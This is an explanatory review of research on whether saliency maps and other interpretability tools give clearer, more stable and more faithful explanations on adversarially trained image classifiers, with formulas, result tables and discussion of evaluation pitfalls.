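# Do interpretability tools work better on adversarially trained networks?

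## What are adversarial training and the interpretability tools tested on it?

Adversarial training trains a neural network on inputs altered, within a set limit, to raise its error as much as possible. Researchers developed it to defend image classifiers, which assign photographs to categories, against people who tamper with the input. A network trained to resist such tampering is called a robust model, while the same architecture trained on unaltered data is called a standard model. Interpretability tools help people find out what a trained network responds to and why it gave a particular output.

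As early as 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy remarked in passing in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial training had made the weights of their digit classifier "significantly more localized and interpretable". In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) cited several studies that also suggested adversarial training makes networks more interpretable. They noted that much research already relied on this idea, although nobody had yet confirmed it.

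### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In the best-known case, Goodfellow and colleagues shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. People cannot tell the two pictures apart, but the classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" and the altered one "gibbon", as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

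The shifts were far from random. Training a classifier means reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The attack uses the derivative of that loss with respect to each pixel value, and moves the value up where the derivative is positive and down where it is negative:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The input gradient, ∇ₓL, is the list of derivatives of L with respect to each pixel value in x. Many saliency maps start from a similar gradient, which is one reason to expect a link between robustness and interpretability.

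Changes this small can matter because a network adds up contributions from many pixels. If a linear classifier has n inputs and weights of average size m, the sign attack shifts its total by εmn, which grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise mostly cancels in the same sum. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network trained on clean digits misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples, and networks trained with random noise of the same size did about as badly, at 86.2% and 90.4%. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%.

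### The training objective and the attack inside it

Standard training looks for the weights that minimize the average loss over the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker takes an image x with label y and searches a set S of allowed changes for the change δ that makes the loss largest. In the outer part, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the average of these worst-case losses over the data distribution D.

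A perturbation budget, ε, sets the size of S, and a norm sets its shape. Under the L∞ norm, the attacker can change every pixel value by up to ε at once. Under the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes can't exceed ε, so the attacker can make large changes to a few values or small changes to all of them. An L2 budget of 3 recurs in this literature. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, this budget lets an attacker change every value by about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two brightness levels out of 255. The attacker could instead turn three black pixels white and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

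The inner maximum has no exact solution that anyone can compute for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which applies the panda attack repeatedly in smaller steps:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the training image.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Take a step of fixed size in the direction that raises the loss. Under L∞ the step follows the sign of the gradient; under L2 it follows the gradient itself, rescaled to the length of the step.
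4. If the step has left the allowed set, return to the nearest point inside it. This is the projection. Under L∞ it clips each pixel's change to the range from −ε to ε, and under L2 it shrinks the whole change to length ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then use the altered image, with its original label, for an ordinary update of the weights.

The next time the image comes up, the attack starts over against the updated weights. Seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes to every batch, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

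To test whether so crude a search finds anything close to the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different altered images but at nearly the same loss, without outliers. This is good evidence that other attacks relying on gradients will not do much better, though other kinds of search might. At large budgets, networks trained on the single-step attack learned to handle only that narrow family of alterations and stayed defenceless against PGD. Small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, even where the same architecture could learn the task from clean data.

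On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their best network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels. The public leaderboard RobustBench now lists a 2023 model, trained with 50 million extra synthetic images, at 93.27% clean and 71.07% robust accuracy on the same dataset. But much of the interpretability research used models from the earlier period.

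### The reference ResNet-50

One of those models, a ResNet-50, appears repeatedly. It is a convolutional network with 50 layers, trained on the 1.2 million photographs and 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Its training attack has an L2 budget of 3 and takes 7 steps of size 0.5, so it can cover a distance of 3.5, slightly more than the budget. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) ran its main experiments on a reduced version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, and used this model to repeat two of them on the full dataset. The code is in the *robustness package*, a library from Mądry's group at MIT that handles both adversarial training and several interpretability tools, which probably helped make these settings common.

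Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, applied the same settings to three architectures and measured the price:

| Network | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, robust | Accuracy under attack, standard | Accuracy under attack, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.52% | 39.83% | 0.18% | 22.27% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.78% | 43.57% | 0.08% | 31.23% |
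| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 57.90% | 0.35% | 36.11% |

So adversarial training lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 18 points, and the network is still only relatively robust, misclassifying nearly two thirds of attacked photographs. It does much better against weaker attacks. At an L2 budget of 0.5, MadryLab measured 54.42% accuracy for the robust ResNet-50 and 3.35% for the standard one. Longer attacks at the full budget make little difference, with accuracy at 35.16% after 20 steps and 35.09% after 100.

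The loss in clean accuracy also varies with the attack budget, the training recipe and the width of the network. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared ResNet-50s trained at nine L2 budgets. Clean accuracy was 75.80% for the standard model, 75.59% at a budget of 0.05, 73.16% at 0.5, 70.43% at 1 and 62.83% at 3. That last figure is five points higher than the reference model's at the same budget. The training recipe used three large attack steps instead of the reference model's seven small ones, and differed in some other ways. At budget 3, a network four times as wide lost about eight points, compared with thirteen for the ordinary ResNet-50.

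The gap in accuracy also makes explanations harder to compare, since a robust model's saliency map may look odd simply because the model misclassified the image. Chen and colleagues therefore compare each pair of networks only on images that both classify correctly. For ResNet-50, this leaves 27,343 of the 50,000 validation images.

### Four kinds of tool

A saliency map is an image showing how much each pixel or region counts towards one prediction, and a method that produces such maps is called an attribution method. *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), covers the main families. Gradient-based methods start from the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. This gradient alone is noisy, and it misses a feature whose effect has levelled off, because the gradient there is zero however much the feature contributed. Integrated Gradients addresses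 the second problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a blank baseline image to the real one, then multiplying by the difference between the two images. CAM-based (class activation mapping) methods such as Grad-CAM use gradients to weight the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of regions. Perturbation-based methods mask or alter parts of the image and record how the output changes, which measures the effect directly but takes many passes through the network.

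Feature visualization aims to show what a part of the network, usually one neuron or one convolutional channel (a unit), responds to in general rather than in a given photograph. The procedure starts from noise or an arbitrary picture and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation, much as PGD changes them to raise the loss. On standard models, this alone tends to produce patterns that people cannot make sense of. Practitioners therefore add regularizers, which are constraints that favour smooth or natural-looking images. Engstrom and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the model and which from the regularizer.

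Representation inversion works on a whole layer at once. Engstrom and colleagues define the representation R(x) of an image as the activations of the network's second-to-last layer, from which a final linear step computes the class scores. Given a target image x₂ and an unrelated starting image x₁, inversion looks for the change δ that makes the two representations match:

$$\min_\delta \; \lVert R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2) \rVert_2$$

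If the result resembles the target, the representation has kept roughly what a person would notice in the target. If it still looks like the starting image, the network has almost the same representation for two images that people would never confuse.

Concept dissection labels a network's units with the concepts they respond to. For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled images in which annotators had marked about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to object parts and scenes. For each unit, they take the places where its activation is in the top 0.5% and compare them with the area marked for each concept. The score is the intersection of the two areas divided by their union. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but the ranking of networks stayed the same at other thresholds. Human raters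 accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. A unit that responds consistently to something outside the list of concepts still scores badly. A unit may also respond to several concepts, because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions (superposition). Researchers now often train sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks meant to separate such mixtures.

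Bau and colleagues also rotated the 256 units of one layer at random, so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones. The layer lost no information, and a network that undoes the rotation makes exactly the same predictions, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Interpretability therefore has to be measured separately from how well the network classifies.

### Three meanings of "works better"

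Nielsen and colleagues say an explanation method should be an accurate proxy for the model's decision process and should be understandable to people. They also list uses for explanations, such as debugging a model or supporting a later decision. A tool might therefore work better on robust models because its output is clearer to people, because it is more faithful to what the model uses, or because it lets someone do a task they could not do before. Studies in this field often measure only one of these three.

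In the panda example, the standard classifier's input gradient looks like static when printed as a picture, so it fails as an explanation for people. But it describes exactly how the loss responds to very small changes in the pixels, and following its signs was enough to change the label to gibbon. That makes it useful enough for an attacker, but an engineer who suspects that the classifier relies on bamboo in the background learns almost nothing from it. If the engineer blurred the gradient until a soft patch covered the panda, most viewers would think the map had improved. But the blurring would remove the fine detail that changed the label, and the patch's shape would come partly from the blur. An engineer who trusted this map might stop looking for the bamboo. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested separately from appearance, for example by deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest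 and recording how far the class score falls.

Unlike blurring, adversarial training changes the model as well as the map. Someone who deploys the standard ResNet-50 for its 18 extra points of accuracy therefore learns little about it from a clear and faithful map of the robust version.

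## Are the saliency maps of robust models clearer and more stable?

The first evidence that robust models have clearer saliency maps was visual. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained standard and robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet, then plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that a person would pick out. Tsipras and colleagues only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest, without smoothing, so the outlines came from the networks. Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned.

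Tsipras and colleagues argue that adversarial training forces a network to ignore tiny pixel changes, as people do, so the network and people rely on similar features. But their evidence was a small number of images for readers to judge by eye, and they described the experiments as "only exploratory".

Later experiments in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) used LPIPS, a measure of how alike two pictures look, to compare each gradient with the direction in which the image would most quickly become more probable under the data distribution. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, excessively robust models also lost accuracy and alignment. So a stronger attack in training doesn't always give a clearer map, and studies with different perturbation budgets can disagree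 for that reason alone.

In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) visually compared saliency maps from skin cancer classifiers. They trained a ResNet-18 with and without an L2 attack on 2,400 photographs, divided equally among melanoma, ordinary moles and benign keratosis. The robust model's maps were sharper and lay mostly inside the lesion. On one melanoma, Integrated Gradients highlighted the areas where the colour varied, a common sign of the disease. Further training the robust model's later layers without the attack, at a low learning rate, made the maps sharper still.

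They judged the maps by eye because they thought the existing numerical tests, which perturb the input, were unsuitable for robust models. They also showed failures, in which the robust model's map highlighted hairs or dark regions, or was noisy. The attack budget greatly affected the maps, and the best budget seemed to differ from image to image. A highlighted hair is hard to interpret. The map may be wrong, or the network may really be using hairs to diagnose cancer, in which case the map is accurate and a doctor needs to see it.

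### Sparsity

One part of clarity is easy to measure. A map that spreads its attribution over the whole photograph is harder to read than one that concentrates it on a few pixels. Economists use the Gini index to measure how unequally a population shares its income, and the same index measures how unequally pixels share the attribution. With the absolute attributions sorted from smallest, a₍₁₎, to largest, a₍d₎, it is

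$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{a_{(k)}}{\lVert a \rVert_1} \cdot \frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

In a map of four pixels, the values 1, 1, 1, 1 give an index of 0, and the values 1, 1, 1, 7 give 0.45. The values 0, 0, 0, 1 give 0.75, the maximum for four pixels. On a full photograph the maximum is almost 1. Normally distributed noise scores about 0.41. Multiplying the whole map by a constant doesn't change the index, which is useful here because robust models tend to have smaller gradients.

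Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, measured how much the index rose on three image datasets and two tables of data, one about mushrooms and one about spam emails. They compared L∞ adversarial training with L1 regularization, an older technique that penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and so pushes many weights to zero. With Integrated Gradients, the gains over standard training were:

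| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, L1 regularization | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

On the tabular datasets, the models have a single layer, so sparse weights directly give sparse attributions, and L1 regularization does nearly as well as adversarial training. On the image datasets, where the networks are deep, L1 regularization achieves much less. DeepSHAP, another attribution method, gave similar gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so the effect doesn't depend on Integrated Gradients.

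Whether the maps become clearer may depend on the norm of the attack. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) found that gradients became sparser as the L∞ budget grew, even at small budgets that barely reduced clean accuracy. Most gradient values were very small, though few were exactly zero. For ResNet-50s on ImageNet, they counted the values below fixed thresholds, a count that also rises if the whole gradient shrinks. On CIFAR-10, Hoyer sparsity also rose, and like the Gini index it ignores overall scale. It did not rise with training against L2 attacks, which fits their theory that an L∞ limit acts as a penalty on the sum of absolute gradient values. The skin-lesion models were trained against L2 attacks, so sparsity probably doesn't explain why their maps were easier to read.

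### Stability under noise

A clear map is not much use if adding noise to the photograph changes it. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, in *SAM* (2020), took 1,735 ImageNet photographs that standard and robust versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 all classified correctly. They added random noise to each photograph and compared the gradients before and after using Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of all the pixels. The robust models' average correlation was about 36 times as high as the standard models'. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the standard models' average must have been below 0.03, meaning that almost nothing of their original ranking remained.

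The robust models' maps also changed less when the researchers altered the attribution method's settings. One method, Meaningful Perturbation, searches for the smallest area of the image that can be blurred to remove the predicted class. In one of the most extreme examples, the maps produced with different blur radii had a structural similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical) of 0.27 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.85 for the robust network.

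SmoothGrad cleans up a saliency map by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. Bansal and colleagues found that as the number of copies grew, a standard ResNet-50's maps came to look more like a robust ResNet-50's plain gradients, with their similarity (SSIM) rising by a factor of up to about 1.4. A viewer could easily conclude that the two networks reason alike, even though smoothing changes only the map and not the network.

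Why should adversarial training steady a map? For a one-layer network with a convex loss, Chalasani and colleagues proved that adversarial training is the same thing as standard training with a penalty on unstable attributions:

$$L(x,y) + \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert \mathrm{IG}^{L}(x,x') \rVert_1 = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,y)$$

IG^L(x, x′) gives each pixel a share of the change in loss when the image x is altered to x′. The worst attack moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so all the shares have the same sign and their absolute values add up to the total increase. Penalizing the shares therefore adds exactly as much to the training loss as attacking the image does. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, and the penalty applies to shares of a loss change, which are only a proxy for changes in the saliency map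 a person sees.

One-layer networks are also a poor guide to what a viewer would notice in a deep network's saliency map. Their gradient is always the same list of weights multiplied by a single number, so noise can make the map brighter or dimmer, or reverse its sign, but it can't move the highlighted area. Finding out what noise does to the maps of deep networks requires experiments.

### Three training regimes

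In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) ran the broadest comparison. For each of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a subset of ImageNet with ten easy classes), they trained one network normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an extra smoothing step inside the network. They then tested plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on 1,000 images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly.

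They measured stability from two sides. On the input side, they added noise that left the prediction unchanged and computed the SSIM of the maps before and after. On the output side, they used relative output stability (ROS), which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's class scores:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert (\phi(x)-\phi(x'))/\phi(x) \rVert}{\max(\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min})}$$

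φ(x) is the map, z(x) the list of class scores, and x′ any slightly altered image with the same predicted class. ε_min is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a high ROS means an unstable map.

For faithfulness they used ROAD, a deletion test that fills the gaps with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels and records how far the accuracy falls. A higher score means a larger fall. Each cell gives the results for standard, adversarial and smoothed adversarial training, in that order:

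| Dataset and method | Gini index | ROS (lower is better) | ROAD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, plain gradient | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 0.42 / 0.49 / 0.49 |
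| ImageNette, plain gradient | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.67 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.38 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser in all six rows, by a lot on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but by very little on ImageNette. The ImageNette result is hard to interpret because the attack had a budget of only 1/255, compared with 0.1 on the other two datasets. Even with that small budget, adversarial training lowered the network's clean accuracy by 25 points, and the network was barely robust, classifying only 12.2% of attacked images correctly.

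The maps of adversarially trained networks were also more stable under input noise on every dataset, but their relative output stability (ROS) got worse in every row of the table. Bhusal and colleagues call this a trade-off, in which the map can change even when the network's output hardly does.

Robust models' worse ROS scores may be partly a result of how ROS is calculated, which is to divide the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores. Suppose a small change to the image alters a standard model's map by 40% and its class scores by 10 units, but alters a robust model's map by 10% and its scores by 2 units. The robust map changes only a quarter as much, but its ratio is 5 and the standard map's is 4, so ROS ranks it as less stable. Adversarial training is designed to keep the scores stable, which makes the denominator small. The numerator also divides each pixel's change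 by its original value, so in a sparse map, where many values are near zero, tiny changes can count as large ones. A worse ROS therefore doesn't mean that the map visibly changes more. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) makes the related argument that tests of attribution methods should separate the method's faults from the network's.

Adversarial training clearly raised the ROAD scores for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, but not on Fashion-MNIST. The plain gradient's scores rose only on CIFAR-10. Comparing the scores across networks is risky because one network may be more sensitive to missing pixels than another.

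### Smoothing inside the network

To improve ROS, Bhusal and colleagues put a small block after the first convolutional or residual block of the network. It blurs each channel of the feature map A with a fixed 3-by-3 Gaussian filter, recombines the channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A))$$

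The blur weakens sharp local fluctuations, which would otherwise carry through to the input gradient. Adding back the original lets the network keep its detail. Because the blur is part of the network, the result is still the network's actual gradient.

The smoothed networks had almost the same Gini index as the ordinary adversarially trained ones. Their ROS was lower in every row but always stayed above the standard model's. For plain gradients, smoothing reversed about two thirds of the increase in ROS on Fashion-MNIST and most of the small increase on ImageNette, but on CIFAR-10 it only reduced ROS from 2.55 to 2.54. Smoothing also lowered clean accuracy on ImageNette by another four points.

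Other filters gave mixed results. On ImageNette, mean and median filters lowered the plain gradient's ROS to 2.52 and 2.55, below the standard model's 2.74. For Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, ROS was worse with these two filters than with adversarial training alone.

### What viewers thought

Bhusal and colleagues also surveyed 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw plain-gradient maps for ten Fashion-MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images from all three kinds of network, in random order and without knowing which network produced which map. They rated how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that the map gave enough information to understand the decision and that it made them trust the classification.

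| Training | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

This is much better evidence than a few printed examples, and the gain from adversarial training is large. Still, the students' average answer for the adversarially trained networks was close to 3, the neutral point of the scale. Some wrote that these maps were sharper but missed structure around the object. In the direct comparison, the students clearly preferred the smoothed maps, and some praised them for showing the important features without too much noise.

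The study measured only opinions. Participants didn't have to predict what a network would do with a new image or find a mistake in the network, so the results don't show whether their higher trust was justified.

### Attacks on the map

A deliberate attack is a harder test than random noise. An attacker can search for a tiny change to the image that keeps the predicted class but moves the highlighted pixels, for example to hide what a medical classifier relied on. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, studied such attacks and first examined how researchers score them. The usual score is the share of top-ranked pixels that remain top-ranked after the attack. This score may fall sharply if every highlighted pixel moves one place to the left, even though the map looks the same.

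A tolerant stability score counts a highlighted pixel as preserved if it is within a few pixels of one highlighted in the original saliency map. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, allowing a shift of one pixel raised one version of the score from about 40% to over 90%. In a survey, about 70% of answers agreed better with the tolerant score than with the strict one, which requires pixels to match exactly.

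Adversarial training made Integrated Gradients harder to attack, by either score, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, traffic signs and a dataset of flowers. The method in *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which trains the network directly to keep its Integrated Gradients steady, did the same. But *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) includes examples of successful attacks on the maps of adversarially robust models.

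Kamath and colleagues conclude that the advantage of adversarial training disappears on larger datasets. Their evidence comes from ResNet-50s on ImageNet:

| Attribution method | Strict overlap, standard | Strict overlap, robust | Within three pixels, standard | Within three pixels, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
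| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

This doesn't quite support the conclusion. Each value in the images was moved up or down at random, so the table doesn't measure how well the maps resist a deliberate attack. The result also depends on the method. For DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those on a reference image, the robust model's overlap is nearly twice as high.

Chance also inflates the tolerant score on maps that look like static. If 1,000 top pixels are scattered randomly across a 224-by-224 image, about 62% of all pixels are within three places of one of them. A standard model's map could therefore reshuffle completely and still score around 0.62. Chance raises the score of a robust model's map much less, because its top pixels cluster along edges.

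The strict overlap is evidence against the claim that robust gradients are always steadier, although the Spearman correlations that Bansal and colleagues measured on the same dataset support it. The two tests used different kinds of noise, and Spearman correlation compares the ranking of all the pixels, while the overlap compares only the top ones. Perhaps many pixels along an edge have nearly equal gradients in a robust model, so a little noise changes which ones rank highest without changing the outline. Applying both scores to the same noisy images could test this.

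### Choosing the penalty on the attack

Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, tried to design the attack so that it produces the kind of map they wanted. Ordinary adversarial training gives the attacker a fixed budget. They instead let the attacker choose any change δ but subtract a cost h(δ) from its gains. For small changes, this amounts to a penalty on the input gradient:

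$$\max_\delta \big[ L(f(x+\delta),y) - h(\delta) \big] \approx L(f(x),y) + h^{*}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

The function h* is the Fenchel conjugate of h, which gives the matching gradient penalty for each attack cost. A fixed L∞ budget corresponds to an L1 penalty (the sum of absolute gradient values), which favours a few strong pixels. A group penalty favours whole patches, and an elastic net adds the squared gradient values to the L1 penalty to make the pattern more stable.

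On ImageNette, the L1 version with a coefficient of 0.01 raised the Gini index from 0.47 to 0.57, and its accuracy was 90.5%, slightly above the 89.0% from standard training. With a coefficient of 0.10, the index reached 0.66, but accuracy fell to 78.9%. These gains are far larger than the 0.02 that Bhusal and colleagues found for plain gradients on the same dataset, which suggests that their small gain was due more to their weak attack or choice of network than to the photographs.

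Gong and colleagues also used DiffROAR, which compares how well the pixels that a map ranks highest and lowest predict the class. The score rose from 1.81 for standard training to 2.95 at the smallest L1 coefficient, then dropped to 1.97 at the largest, where the maps were sparsest, so sparser maps did not always score higher.

A problem similar to the one the students complained about appeared on an artificial dataset for which the correct map was known. Adversarial training with the L1 penalty raised the share of distinguishing pixels that the map highlighted from 44% to 65%. But when the correct map also included pixels that only showed where the object was, the share highlighted fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, because the sparser map left out the weaker evidence.

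The saliency maps of their trained networks also resisted deliberate attacks much better than those of standard networks, even when the standard maps were cleaned up with SmoothGrad or a similar method. ImageNette has full-sized photographs but only ten classes, so if the advantage really does disappear on ImageNet, large images are unlikely to be the whole reason.

Saliency maps can also change when a network is retrained. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed in their random starting weights and in a tenth of their training data, and found that adversarial training made the two networks' maps more alike. Sparsified SmoothGrad, a method for cleaning up maps, also scored high on SSIM, a measure of image similarity, but only because its maps were mostly blank. The pixels it highlighted were in different places. Bhusal and colleagues also used SSIM in their noise tests,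 so blank background may account for some of the stability they found.

The same technique can make a saliency map more like a pattern that people chose in advance. Gong and colleagues used records of where bird experts looked and made the attack penalize gradients outside those areas. The overlap between the top 5% of the saliency map and the experts' gaze rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. The maps then highlighted the bird's head, where the experts had looked, but this overlap doesn't show whether the network needs the head to identify the bird.

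## Why does adversarial training change the gradients?

Gong and colleagues could shape saliency maps by choosing the attacker's costs because an attack on the image acts like a penalty on the input gradient. The link takes only a short calculation. If a change δ to the image x is small, the loss rises by roughly the gradient multiplied by the change:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L(x)\cdot\delta$$

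The attacker wants the last term to be as large as the perturbation budget ε allows. Under the L∞ norm, the best attack is the sign attack from the panda example, which gains ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. Under the L2 norm, it follows the gradient itself and gains ε times the gradient's length. One formula covers both cases:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*, \qquad \|g\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le 1} g\cdot u$$

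The starred norm is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. The dual of L∞ is L1, and L2 is its own dual. For small budgets, adversarial training is therefore roughly standard training plus a penalty on the size of the gradient, measured in this dual norm.

### One bright pixel or a hundred faint ones

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so its gradient is the list of weights. Suppose an image has one pixel of value 1 and 100 pixels of value 0.1. One linear classifier uses only the bright pixel, with a weight of 1. Another uses only the 100 faint pixels, with a weight of 0.1 each. Both give the image a score of 1, so if the decision flips at 0, both have a margin of 1.

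| Classifier | Margin | After an L∞ attack of 0.2 | After an L2 attack of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, weight 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 pixels, weight 0.1 each | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The L∞ attacker can lower every pixel by 0.2. This reduces the first classifier's score by 0.2 and the second's by 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2, which is enough to reverse the second's decision. (The faint pixels end up at −0.1, which is possible if values are measured from an average brightness.) The L2 attacker has to divide its budget among the pixels, so its best attack on the second classifier lowers each faint pixel by only 0.02 and reduces the score by 0.2 in total. The dual norms give the same result, since the two lists of weights have L1 norms of 1 and 10 but the same L2 norm of 1. L∞ training therefore favours the classifier with the sparse map, while standard training and L2 training favour neither.

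A classifier could also use all 101 pixels. Suppose the other class is the same picture with every sign reversed. The linear classifier that withstands the largest L2 attack has weights proportional to the picture, so its saliency map is a copy of the picture. The classifier that withstands the largest L∞ attack still uses only the bright pixel. So a saliency map can become clearer either by resembling the image or by becoming sparse, and the norm of the attack affects which one happens.

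For deep networks, the formula is only approximate, because the loss may curve within the budget. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) describe an extreme case in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding a low-amplitude, high-frequency sine wave to the loss hardly changes its value but can change its gradient enormously. The formula would count this as a huge penalty, but a real attacker with a finite budget gains at most the wave's height from this, so adversarial training puts little pressure on the network to remove the wave.

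### A theorem about sparse gradients

Lunk and colleagues proved that this kind of penalty selects among classifiers in a simple type of neural network. Their networks have two layers, with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The theorem lets the amount of training data and the number of hidden units grow without limit, while the attack budget and the weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) shrink to zero at matching rates. The trained networks, or at least a subsequence of them, then approach a classifier f that has the lowest possible loss and, among all such classifiers, minimizes

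$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,(\mu_0(x)+\mu_1(x))\,dx \;+\; \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

Here μ₀ and μ₁ describe how the images of the two classes are distributed, so the first term is the average size of the gradient over the data. The second term measures how large the weights of a very wide network must be to compute f, and α is the limit of the ratio of weight decay to attack budget. With L∞ attacks, the first term is the average L1 norm of the gradient, which favours sparse gradients.

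In this limit, adversarial training only chooses among equally good classifiers, so it makes the gradient sparser without reducing accuracy. That fits the finding that even small L∞ budgets made gradients sparser while barely lowering clean accuracy.

The assumptions are restrictive. There are only two classes, and the data must have some density everywhere in the region. The attacker's budget shrinks to zero, whereas people use robust models because they withstand attacks of a noticeable size. The training objective adds a term to the clean loss for how far an attacker can push the network's output towards the wrong class. This equals ordinary adversarial training only for certain loss functions, which do not include the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. Lunk and colleagues expect the result to extend to deep residual networks but have not proved it.

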